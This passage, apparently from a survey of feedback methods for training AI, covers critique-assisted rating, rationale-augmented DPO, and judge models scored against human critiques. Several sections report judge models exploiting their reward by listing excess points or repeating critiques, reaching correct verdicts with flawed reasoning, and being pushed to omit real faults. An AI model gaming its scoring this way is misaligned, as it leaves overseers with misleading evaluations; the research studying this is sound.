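CriticGPT's critiques included invented bugs and trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT's, but much more often than people's. McAleese and colleagues describe the rate as "still quite high". Raters who edited CriticGPT's critiques had a lower rate than CriticGPT alone, but a higher one than people working without it.

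Some of these false alarms are the price of thoroughness. When CriticGPT writes a critique, a search procedure generates 28 candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of passages criticised.

Raising m produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues do not know which value of m would help raters most. To find out, they would have to collect separate preference data and train a model for each value of m, which they considered too expensive.

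In Saunders's study, help from the model barely changed the share of bad critiques. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 71% of critiques from raters with help and 73% from raters without, so more than a quarter were wrong in both conditions. Raters with help submitted more critiques, so they also submitted more wrong ones.

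OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down this far only 6% of the time. The difference exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those were presumably worse to begin with. Some reviewers may also have accepted unwarranted complaints, just as translators in Riley's study accepted some of the planted false marks.

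### Do suggested critiques widen the record or steer it?

Raters record more faults when they are given suggestions. In the misleading summaries, raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with suggestions. These flaws were meant to be serious and hard to spot. A rater who finds one only because of a suggestion still has a legitimate reason to reject the summary.

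It is less clear whether raters who see model suggestions still contribute their own observations. Saunders and colleagues report that these raters accepted about as many suggestions as unassisted raters wrote critiques. If raters working alone write 100 critiques, raters with help would submit about 150, with about 100 coming from the model and only 50 from the raters themselves. The other 50 critiques they would have written alone may have matched some of the model's suggestions, in which case nothing is lost. But the suggestions may instead have displaced objections that the model would never have raised.

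Two other results suggest displacement, though neither proves it. With help, raters found 0.34 more valid critiques per misleading summary, but only 0.06 more "novel" ones, a difference within the margin of error. "Novel" presumably means different from the planted flaw. In the CriticGPT study, raters often kept the model's comments or deleted mistaken ones, but less often added their own, and the edited critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's alone.

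Displacement would affect rare objections most. If one rater in ten holds an objection, and suggestions make those raters half as likely to write it down, the chance that a group of ten records it falls from 65% to 40%. Adding raters won't fully make up for this if they all see suggestions from the same model, because they will all be prompted to agree with the same points. McAleese and colleagues raise a similar concern about training, that critics may add "new consistent biases" to the labels.

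Human and model feedback focus on different things. In a sample of 50 pieces of feedback from each, Chen and colleagues found that 36% of the human feedback addressed formatting, compared with 14% of InstructGPT's. InstructGPT's feedback addressed logic more often (46%, compared with 30% for humans). A current model's feedback would differ from InstructGPT's, but it probably still wouldn't match a person's.

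Models also can't always describe the faults they detect. Saunders and colleagues found that their model was better at recognising a poor summary than at writing a critique that showed what was wrong with it. This gap remained in larger models. Raters who rely on a model's suggestions will therefore see the faults that are easiest to put into words.

Steering matters most on questions of taste. In the sourdough example, a critic might correctly point out that A never mentions throwing half the starter away. A rater who had been about to reject B as condescending might accept the suggestion and pick B. The resulting critique would be accurate, but neither it nor the label would record the rater's first objection. Saunders and colleagues see an advantage for subjective tasks, because raters could rank the critiques they care about without having to think of them all. That would work for raters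 who recognise their own objection in the list.

The obvious precaution is to have raters write their reasons before they see the suggestions, and to store the two separately. The data OpenAI released from the summary experiment already records which critiques the model offered, which ones raters used and what the raters wrote. This open use of machine-written text is at least easier to study than secret pasting from a chatbot.

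### Adding reasons to preference pairs

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, kept ordinary preference labels and attached a reason to each. They extended DPO, the method that CH-Wang and colleagues later used. For each pair, the loss is

−log sigmoid( β × [ log( P(chosen) / P_start(chosen) ) − log( P(rejected) / P_start(rejected) ) ] ) − γ × log P(reason | question, chosen beats rejected)

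P is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and P_start is the probability that the original model gave it. The first part is standard DPO, which falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the original. The second part falls as the model gets better at writing the reason when it is shown which answer was chosen. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

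The formula treats the choice and the reason as a single event. The probability of that event is the probability of the choice multiplied by the probability of the reason given the choice, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. This derivation implies a γ of 1, but the researchers made γ adjustable. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long reason can dominate the loss. If the model gives each token of a 40-token reason a probability of 0.5, the second part of the loss is about 28 at a γ of 1. The first part is only 0.3 for a pair that the model ranks correctly with 73% probability.

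Just and colleagues report that models trained with reasons needed as little as a third of the data that ordinary DPO required. With the same amount of data, adding reasons raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from, which had no preference training, by 8–9%. Models trained with reasons were also less prone to writing long answers and making things up.

Language models, rather than raters, wrote all of these reasons. The researchers showed a model the question and both answers, told it which answer was preferred, and asked it to explain why. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer were good enough for this. The explanations cost almost nothing, and a developer can add them to any existing preference dataset.

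Such an explanation can't contain anything new about the rater. In the notation of information theory,

I(rater's actual reason; machine's explanation | question, answers, label) = 0

The language model that wrote the explanation knew only the question, the answers and the label, so the explanation reveals nothing further about why this rater chose as they did. The gains must come from something else, probably the language model's general knowledge of what makes answers good, which the explanation makes explicit for the model in training.

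So better training results alone don't justify paying people for rationales. Human rationales would have to improve on machine-written ones, which are nearly free. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since NVIDIA's judge became less accurate when it trained on HelpSteer2's full justifications. But the two experiments used reasons in different ways, and neither directly compared human reasons with machine ones.

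People's own reasons should be most valuable when a language model would predict them incorrectly. Just and colleagues noticed that the trained model's answers became much shorter when the explanations mentioned conciseness, so a wrong reason can train the model toward the wrong behavior. A language model given the sourdough answers and the label could reasonably predict that the rater wanted something brief. Training on that prediction would produce shorter answers that might be just as condescending. A developer could find out how common such errors are by collecting human reasons for a few hundred pairs and comparing them with the language model's predictions.

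### What users write without being asked

Chatbot users give written feedback for free when they reply "that's the wrong year" or "shorter, please". They do so without guidelines, a menu of reasons or a minimum length. Datasets built from these conversations have mostly discarded the wording. WildFeedback turns the replies into preference pairs, and WildFB turns them into satisfaction ratings.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to keep more of the content. Their system, SLIFT, has a language model split each reply into separate points and sort them into three groups:

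- *Fix*: something that every valid answer to the original request must get right, such as a fact or a length limit the user had set.
- *Spec*: an optional refinement, such as explaining the idea with a kitchen analogy.
- *Null*: a new request, or a remark too vague or contradictory to act on.

Each group has a different effect on training. Fixes change the model's default behaviour. For every token of the logged answer, training minimises

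D(G, H) + λ × D(G, B)

where D measures how far apart two sets of predictions for the next token are. G is the prediction of the model in training, H is what the original model predicts when it can see the user's corrections, and B is what it predicts when it can't. The first part teaches the model to behave as if it had already received the corrections. The second discourages unrelated changes.

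A separate component, trained on the Spec points, reads the request and the model's draft answer and either leaves the draft unchanged or suggests a refinement. This should keep a preference for kitchen analogies from spreading to every answer. Null points have no effect.

SLIFT performed well on two benchmarks, although one, MemoryBench, uses simulated feedback. Sorting the feedback is the difficult part, and a language model does it without asking the user. Suppose the person with the sourdough starter received answer B and replied, "No need to talk to me like a child. When can I bake with it?" The question about baking is a new request and would count as Null. The complaint could be a Fix, if no good answer is condescending, or a Spec, if only some people mind the tone. Treating it as a Fix changes the default for everyone, while treating it as a Spec means the model has to predict from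 the request and its draft when the refinement applies.

Replies like "this is useless" will mostly end up as Null, because they don't say what to change. A paid rater who wrote that could be asked for a reason, but most users have no reason to explain themselves. Many annoyed users probably don't reply at all. Someone who found B condescending but got the answer they needed could just close the window.

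## Checking judge models against human critiques

NVIDIA's judge model became less accurate when it learned to imitate raters' justifications. In later projects, the judge model writes its own critique, and a program checks it against the justification a person wrote about the same two answers.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Suppose a judge model compares the two sourdough answers and writes, "A is better, because B tells the user to throw away half the starter, which would kill it." Throwing half away is normal practice, so the critique is false. But the verdict matches the rater's choice, and training that rewards only the verdict will make critiques like this more likely.

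A judge can often be right by luck because there are only two possible verdicts. If it spots the deciding fault in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right verdicts will be guesses. In maths, a wrong method seldom gives the right number, so rewarding the final answer works much better there.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. A user wanted ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human critique made four points. Answer A never named the product, used hashtags and ran over the limit, while answer B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred B, as the human had. o3's critique included three of the four points. o3-mini's included none of them, and credited B for its emoji and for a heading that described the ads as under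 100 characters, without checking their length.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points didn't match the human critique closely enough. The last column of the table shows how many right verdicts to expect from luck alone. If every wrong verdict were an unlucky guess, about as many right verdicts should be lucky guesses.

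| Judge model | Verdicts that were right | Right verdicts with a flawed critique | Expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26.1% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 33.6% | 24% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65% | 44.2% | 54% |

The paper says the problem affects 20–30% of right verdicts, although two of these three models are above that range. The two stronger models also have more flawed critiques than luck alone would explain. Either they often reach the right verdict for a bad reason, or the check is too strict. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the critiques, including its own.

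The quality of a judge's critiques seems to affect how well it trains other models. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges that picked the right HelpSteer3 answer about equally often, 74.7% and 74.1% of the time. By the researchers' own measure, 59% of the first judge's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, against 40% of the second's. They then used each judge to train a small language model. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the performance of the model trained with the first judge collapsed, while the other model improved. The comparison covers only two judges, which also differed in other ways.

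Lai and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone. Its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, while the share of right verdicts with flawed critiques rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. A smaller judge showed no such increase.

### Scoring a critique against the rater's

Wang, Wang and colleagues call their method RM-NLHF. It pays the judge a bonus when its critique resembles the rater's. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, reads both texts and picks out the key arguments, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. It then counts the matches. To match, two arguments must concern the same answer and point in the same direction, so praising A for its detail doesn't match praising B for its detail. The score is

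F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that the rater also made, and recall is the share of the rater's arguments that the judge made. An F1 above 0.5 earns a process reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. The judge's total reward is then

- −1 if its output has the wrong format
- 0 if its verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ × process reward if its verdict is right

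where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts.

A judge gets no credit for a wrong verdict, however good its critique. The researchers justify this rule by noting that wrong verdicts nearly always came with flawed critiques and that the judge did worse without the rule. But the rule treats the rater's choice as the only correct one. A judge that preferred the second sourdough answer because it mentions discarding half the starter would get no credit, even though its critique would be true and relevant.

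To test the scoring, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or flawed and had three models try to reproduce the labels.

| Model | Asked directly whether the critique is accurate | Comparing key arguments with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| gpt-5-mini | 49% | 86% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 27% | 73% |

Having a human critique to compare with made the task much easier, especially for the cheaper models. The researchers chose gpt-5-mini, which got 42 of the 49 right. With so few items, its true accuracy could be between about 73% and 93%. The paper doesn't report how many of the 49 critiques were sound. If only 13 were, approving every critique would have scored 27%, the same as gpt-4o-mini, and calling every critique flawed would have scored 73%.

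The best result in the test, 94%, came from using recall alone and counting all the arguments. But when the researchers trained a judge on recall, it learned to list far too many points, and its benchmark scores fell. F1 discourages this because every unmatched argument lowers precision. In longer training runs, the judge also exploited the score by repeating the same critique, so the scoring prompt now gives zero for repetition.

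### Pairs that nobody wrote about

Only 36,255 of RM-NLHF's 164,062 training pairs had human critiques, all from HelpSteer3. For the rest, a second model called MetaRM predicts the reward from the question, the two answers and the judge's critique. It learns from the HelpSteer3 pairs, where the researchers can calculate the real reward. On the other pairs, a correct verdict receives a reward of 1 plus the bonus MetaRM predicts.

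MetaRM has to keep learning during training because the judge's critiques change. A version frozen at the start became steadily less accurate. The researchers also tried giving the bonus only where a human critique existed and rewarding only the verdict elsewhere. This worked worse than ignoring the critiques altogether, which they attribute to a conflict between the two kinds of reward.

The bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports that the average rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The effect was larger when the researchers used each judge to train a language model. Four AI graders compared the resulting models on difficult requests. On average, they preferred answers from the model trained with the RM-NLHF judge 52% of the time and answers from the model trained with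 a verdict-only judge 39% of the time.

The judge's critiques also used a wider vocabulary, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only judge. Words like "unusable" and "incorrect" became more common, and "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common. Judges trained only on verdicts seem to drift towards general praise of the preferred response, which does little to explain what was wrong with the other one.

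### Turning critiques into rubrics

RM-NLHF reduces each comparison to a yes or no. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep the individual points. They used 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs from other datasets with only a preference label. Their method has four steps:

1. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a rubric, a short list of claims such as "Response B's multiplication result is wrong."
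2. A second model learns to write rubrics of one to five claims from the question and the two answers alone, so it also works on pairs without a critique.
3. A third model reads the judge's critique and marks each claim as a match, missing or incorrect. "Missing" includes claims that the critique covers only in part, and "incorrect" means that the critique contradicts the claim.
4. The judge earns 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λ × Keypoint-F1 for a right one, with λ set to 0.5.

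With m matches, u missing claims and e incorrect ones,

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Incorrect claims count twice because they lower both precision and recall, whereas missing claims lower only recall. Suppose a rubric has four claims and the judge's critique matches two, omits one and contradicts one. Then m = 2, u = 1 and e = 1, so Keypoint-F1 is 4/7, or 0.57, and the reward for a correct verdict is about 1.29. If the critique had omitted the contradicted claim instead, Keypoint-F1 would have been 4/6, or 0.67.

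The judge writes eight critiques of each pair and learns from the differences in their rewards. If all eight reach the wrong verdict, they all earn zero, so there are no differences to learn from. The judge then revises one of them using the marked rubric, but without being shown the right verdict. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original.

The rubric writer also keeps training on the 48,000 pairs without critiques, learning to write rubrics that score critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for judges built on two open models.

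| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| EnGRICH without the Keypoint-F1 bonus | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| EnGRICH without revisions | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| EnGRICH with a frozen rubric writer | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| EnGRICH with rubrics only on the 12,000 pairs | 67.2% | 67.4% |

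EnGRICH beat verdict-only training by about three points on both models, while RM-NLHF made almost no difference. Training Qwen to imitate the human critiques left it less accurate than before training.

Freezing the rubric writer after it had learned from the human critiques removed nearly all of the gain on Qwen and left Gemma below its baseline. The rubric writer therefore needed a large set of plain labels, as well as the critiques, to learn which of its claims predict people's choices. But when Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 labels and raised the number of human critiques from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, both accuracy and the quality of the judge's critiques improved.

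The Keypoint-F1 bonus had the largest effect on the critiques. With RM-NLHF's scoring prompt, 17% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts had flawed critiques when the bonus was used, compared with 26% without it. For the Qwen judge, the rates were 28% with the bonus and 34% without it.

### When the judge notices more than the rater wrote

All these methods use HelpSteer3's justifications, which NVIDIA limited to 50 words. The judge has no such limit. If it mentions a real fault that the rater saw but had no room to include, the scoring can count that as the judge's mistake.

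Suppose the rater wrote one point, and the judge makes that point and others that are equally true and important. The table shows the score under each method. EnGRICH's column assumes that the rubric contains only the rater's point. The last column is the training reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which depends on where matching points come in the judge's list. Here the rater's point comes last, but if it came first, the reward would always be 1.

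| Extra true points | RM-NLHF: F1 | RM-NLHF: bonus | EnGRICH: Keypoint-F1 | *Outcome Accuracy*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | No | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | No | 1.00 | 0.25 |

If the rater made r points and the judge matched m of them, RM-NLHF gives the judge the bonus only when it makes fewer than 3m − r other points. For example, a judge that matches one of the rater's two points gets the bonus only if it makes no other points. If the rater mentions a fatal error, such as a harmful statement or a serious factual mistake, only that error counts under RM-NLHF's prompt, so r becomes 1.

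This gives the judge an incentive to leave out real faults. For example, an answer might have three serious faults: a wrong date, a missed instruction and a rude tone. The rater has room to write down only one, and is equally likely to choose any of the three.

| The judge names | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|
| One fault | 1 in 3 |
| Two faults | 2 in 3 |
| All three | None, because F1 is exactly 0.5 |

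The judge does best by naming two of the three faults. In practice, raters wouldn't mention all three equally often, and the judge would learn to omit the one they mention least, which is probably the tone if they follow NVIDIA's guidelines. A word limit on the rating form can therefore cause a judge model to omit objections from its critiques years later, starting with the rarest.

Some pressure to be brief is useful, since one judge padded its critiques to raise recall. RM-NLHF also counts only arguments strong enough to decide the choice, so minor remarks shouldn't lower a judge's score. EnGRICH ignores extra points whether they are true or false, which could encourage a judge to pad its critiques with false ones. That doesn't seem to have happened, since EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those from the other methods.

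The raters' word limit still partly constrains EnGRICH. Its rubric writer sees both answers and can include claims that no rater made, but it learned what a rubric looks like from short human critiques. If those critiques seldom mention tone, its rubrics will seldom mention it either. A judge gets no credit for pointing out a fault that is missing from the rubric.

R-Align offers a rough comparison, on the same dataset, for judging how much of the 20–30% is due to strict scoring. Gemini 3 Pro merges the raters' comments into one reference critique, identifies the facts that decided the choice and passes any critique that covers them, without penalising extra points. By this measure, 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts had flawed critiques, less than half of the 26.1% that RM-NLHF found. Gemini 3 Pro may be lenient towards its own family, and its own rate was 5.6%. But GPT-5 and Claude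 Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 11.7% and 12.5% with reasoning switched on, so this leniency doesn't explain the whole gap. Because the two checks differ in several ways, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from penalising extra points.

The 20–30% is better described as the share of correct verdicts whose critique differs from the rater's. It probably overstates the share whose critique is wrong, but it also misses some errors. For example, a critique that matches the rater's only point and adds one false claim scores 0.67 and passes.

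The obvious control is to score one rater's justification against another's. Neither RM-NLHF nor EnGRICH reports this, and two raters' justifications might not match well, since NVIDIA found few points that every rater of an answer had raised. A project could also show raters the judge's unmatched points and ask whether they agree, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did with annotators' explanations. The judge would then no longer be marked down for naming faults that the rater had left out.

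### Human critiques and synthetic ones

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had six language models critique every answer in 5,000 preference pairs. They gave the models one answer at a time, without the rater's choice. A reward model then took each answer and its critique as input and scored the answer.

The results depended on which model wrote the critiques. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 16 points for a reward model built on LLaMA-2 7B, and by 14 points for one built on a 35-billion-parameter model. Critiques from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the weakest of the six, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy from 55% to 43% on reasoning questions and from 60% to 39% on safety questions. Critiques also helped little when the reward model was built on a language model that had already learned from many preferences.

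Ye and colleagues estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 plain preference pairs, because a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques did better than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. This somewhat overstates the value of the critiques, because the reward model needs a new one from GPT-4 Turbo for every answer it scores, so its accuracy partly reflects GPT-4 Turbo's judgment during scoring. To check for this, the researchers had Command R+, another model that wrote critiques, score the answers directly. It did far worse on reasoning than the reward models that used its critiques. But this is a weak control, since Command R+ scored answers out of ten and ties counted as failures.

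Their main experiments included no human critiques, so we can't tell from them whether human critiques would have been better. R-Align comes closer to testing whether machine-written references are enough. Gemini 3 Pro wrote its reference critiques, using the raters' comments for HelpSteer3 and only the correct label for the other datasets. Training a judge against these references cut its rate of flawed critiques on HelpSteer3 to 29.2%, compared with 46.9% after training on verdicts alone. But Gemini 3 Pro also decided which critiques were flawed, so part of the improvement may come from the judge learning to reason like Gemini.

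Researchers disagree about whether human critiques will still be needed. The RM-NLHF paper says they may turn out to be unnecessary, while *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* argues that they will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Its researchers split HelpSteer3's human critiques into separate points, kept the items with three to seven points, and gave 19 models five attempts per item to name the same points. Even the best model named only about 40% of them. Newer models may do better. A low score could mean that the models missed real faults, which would be a reason to collect more human critiques, or that they found real faults the raters didn't write down, which would be a reason to give raters more room.

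### Recovering an expert's criteria from many comments

A rater who writes one point per item can reveal many criteria over time. If a rater mentions a criterion in only one of every five cases where it applies, there is about a 1% chance that they never mention it in 20 such cases.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can work out a reviewer's criteria from comments on particular passages. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the comments, drafts a rubric and uses it to predict what the reviewer said about each marked passage. It then compares its predictions with the real comments and revises the rubric. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that predicts best on separate validation data. The table shows how closely the predictions matched the real comments on new documents, as graded by Gemini from 0 to 10.

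| Comments | No rubric | Three similar past comments | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals, real reviewer | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays, real comments | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical chats, synthetic | 6.62 | 7.08 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Six other expert tasks, synthetic (average) | 1.41 | 2.88 | 3.91 | 4.15 |
| All nine tasks | 2.90 | 3.97 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

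Most of the improvement comes from the synthetic tasks, where a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric. These tasks show that a model can recover criteria known to be in the comments. The researchers could compare the result with the original rubric on six of them. Refinement raised coverage by 1.17 points out of 10 on average and lowered precision by 0.19.

Real experts are harder to predict. For the one reviewer of research proposals, the refined rubric improved predictions by 0.42 points, which is within the variation between runs. The rubric still looks useful. It grew from five criteria to nine, and the new criteria include one about literature reviews that list papers without comparing them and one that covers praise, for instance for well-stated limitations. A developer could show the rubric to the reviewer and ask what is missing, though the study didn't try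 this.

Yoshida and colleagues gave the model the passages the reviewer had commented on, so it never had to predict when the reviewer would say nothing. Pooling more comments also can't recover a criterion that people never write about.

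## Experiments on how and when raters are asked for a reason

The form raters fill in affects what they write. In the experiments comparing scoring with choosing, raters judged AI answers. But the evidence on compulsory reasons comes from people judging web pages for search engines, and the evidence on checklists and instructions comes mostly from opinion and health surveys.

### Scoring answers separately or comparing them

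In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected judgments on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Thirteen crowd workers scored single answers from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the two answers side by side and chose one or called them equal. The researchers combined the judgments of three workers per item, then checked whether the higher-scoring answer was also the one the second group chose.

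| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gave a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

In the paper, the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time, but three-quarters of those disagreements involved a tie. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

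Some of these reversals would have happened without any change of format, because different people did the scoring and the choosing. Among workers who compared the same pairs, a fourth worker matched the verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called the answers equal. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, favoured opposite answers in 8.9% of them, and a change of judge can't explain those reversals.

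Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, recruited 33 raters through a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. At different times, each rater scored the answers separately from 1 to 5 and chose between them side by side. Raters favoured the same answer, or neither, in both formats for 60% of pairs and favoured opposite answers for 12%. Two different raters who both saw the answers side by side chose opposite ones 19% of the time, so changing the format mattered less than changing the rater. The 12% probably overstates the effect of the format, because people also contradict themselves when they repeat an identical task, and no rater in this study repeated one to show how often that happens.

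Dsouza and Kovatchev found about the same overall agreement in both formats, with a kappa of 0.38 for separate scores and 0.40 for choices, and so no support for the common belief that choices are more reliable. But people disagreed over different pairs in the two formats. The amount of disagreement about a pair in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other. A developer who looks for contested answers in one format will therefore miss many that would have shown up in the other.

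Those raters wrote no reasons. Bansal and colleagues did collect reasons for 50 questions with two answers each, but they published only examples, with no counts. In one example, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling that followed a long list of rules. Workers who scored the answers separately gave the longer one 2 out of 7 and the shorter one 4. They listed the rules the longer answer broke, including the word limit. Workers who compared the two preferred the longer answer. One liked that it made "a riddle out of it" and called the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison".

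In this example, people who saw a single answer checked it against the instructions, while at least one person who saw both reacted to the contrast. The paper's abstract describes nearly the opposite pattern, in which people scored the denser answer higher but cared more about accuracy when choosing between answers. A handful of examples can't show which pattern is typical. The difference also disappeared for simple questions, where both groups said so if one answer gave the right fact and the other a wrong one.

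The sourdough answers suggest why the format could matter for tone. A rater who sees only B might give it a high score because the advice is correct and complete. With A beside it, the same rater can see that the advice works well without the remarks about beginners and forgetting.

The evaluation format can also change which trained model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices and another on its scores, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. They measured how often people preferred the picks to an OpenAI model's answers. When people compared answers side by side, the reward model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. A developer who tests only in the format used for training may overestimate the improvement.

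### Making raters give a reason

The best evidence that requiring a reason improves labels comes from web search. Crowd workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, in an experiment first described in *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) and later in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020). In one version, workers only picked a point on a four-point scale. In the other, they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page that supported their judgment. Each version collected five judgments on each of 700 pages and paid 5 cents per judgment. The researchers used existing expert judgments as the correct answers.

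| | Judgment only | Judgment and pasted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per judgment, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The researchers ignored the passages in calculating these figures, so the improvement came from requiring workers to paste a passage, not from the passages themselves. They suggest that having to find evidence made people think harder. It also made cheating pointless, since finding a plausible passage for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the job.

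The two-second difference applies only to workers who had completed at least 20 judgments. They made up 8% of the workforce and did about half the work. Times fell with practice in both versions, but more slowly when workers had to find a passage. In an earlier study of film reviews that Kutlu and colleagues describe, marking the supporting words doubled the time.

Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from careless or hurried workers quitting. Workers could abandon the job, and the pay was the same whether or not they had to find a passage, so these workers had more reason to leave the harder version. The researchers checked another possible explanation, that the harder version attracted more experienced workers, and found no sign of it. Losing careless workers helps when a question has a right answer. It is more of a problem when collecting preferences, because if people who dislike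 writing quit, the dataset no longer includes their tastes.

A box that says "Why?" is also unlikely to produce a 15-point gain, because a program can check whether a pasted sentence appears on the page but can't easily check an opinion. Kutlu and colleagues summarise two experiments with free-text justifications that had less encouraging results. In one, by Drapeau and colleagues, workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after seeing an argument for the other side. Accuracy generally rose, but collecting more labels for the same money worked better. In the other, by Chang and colleagues, asking for justifications did not improve accuracy unless workers also reviewed one another's explanations.

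Reasons can save money when a second person uses them. In a third version of the search experiment, a reviewer saw the first worker's judgment and passage and confirmed or changed the judgment. One worker and one reviewer together reached 85% accuracy, about the same as five workers who gave no reasons. At the speeds of experienced workers, the pair would need roughly 55 seconds of work, compared with 135 for the five.

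### Why a rejection is harder to justify

The workers in the search experiment had more trouble explaining why a page was irrelevant than why it was relevant, which one good passage can prove. No passage can prove that a page is irrelevant, because the useful part might be somewhere else. Some workers pasted a sentence that summed up the page, and one pasted a programming error that the page displayed. Others typed "N/A" or used a stock phrase saying that the text had not helped them decide, which was intended for pages made up mostly of images.

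Asking raters to quote the passage that put them off has the same difficulty, as does span feedback, because raters can't mark text that a response left out. A rater can quote "so you don't forget again", but not a missing instruction to throw half the starter away.

Kutlu and colleagues considered asking workers for a passage only when they called a page relevant. They decided against it because "not relevant" would have been the easier answer, which might have tempted workers to choose it. A feedback form can create the same temptation. If raters have to explain "much better" but not "slightly better", some will probably call large differences slight. If they have to write something whenever they mark both answers as unacceptable, fewer will choose that label. Requiring a reason for every label, or for a random selection, avoids making any particular choice easier.

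A later project on Arabic web search asked judges for passages only when a page was relevant. For irrelevant pages, judges picked from a list of reasons, such as having no relevant information, or wrote their own if none fitted. This makes rejections easier to explain, but judging a page relevant and judging it irrelevant now take different kinds of work and produce reasons in different forms.

Because workers pasted passages as their reasons, Kutlu and colleagues could also compare reasons automatically. They discarded judgments whose passages had little in common with other workers' passages for the same page, which raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. In a larger follow-up, *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018), the same filter reduced accuracy. That study also used workers' reasons to examine their disagreements with the experts, and found that many of the workers' judgments seemed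 valid and that the experts had sometimes been wrong. Keeping only similar reasons is even riskier for preferences, where an unusual reason can be a good one.

### Optional comments

If the reason is optional, many raters will skip it or write very little. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), 36 people taught a model to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve of them saw each prediction with a chart of the weight the model gave each fact, such as age or marital status. They rated the model's reasoning and could explain the rating if they wished.

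Raters left 258 comments across 480 predictions. About 45% of the comments said too little to use, often just that the rater agreed or disagreed. The other 142 cover at most about 30% of the predictions. Even raters who explained themselves usually mentioned just one fact about the person the prediction was about.

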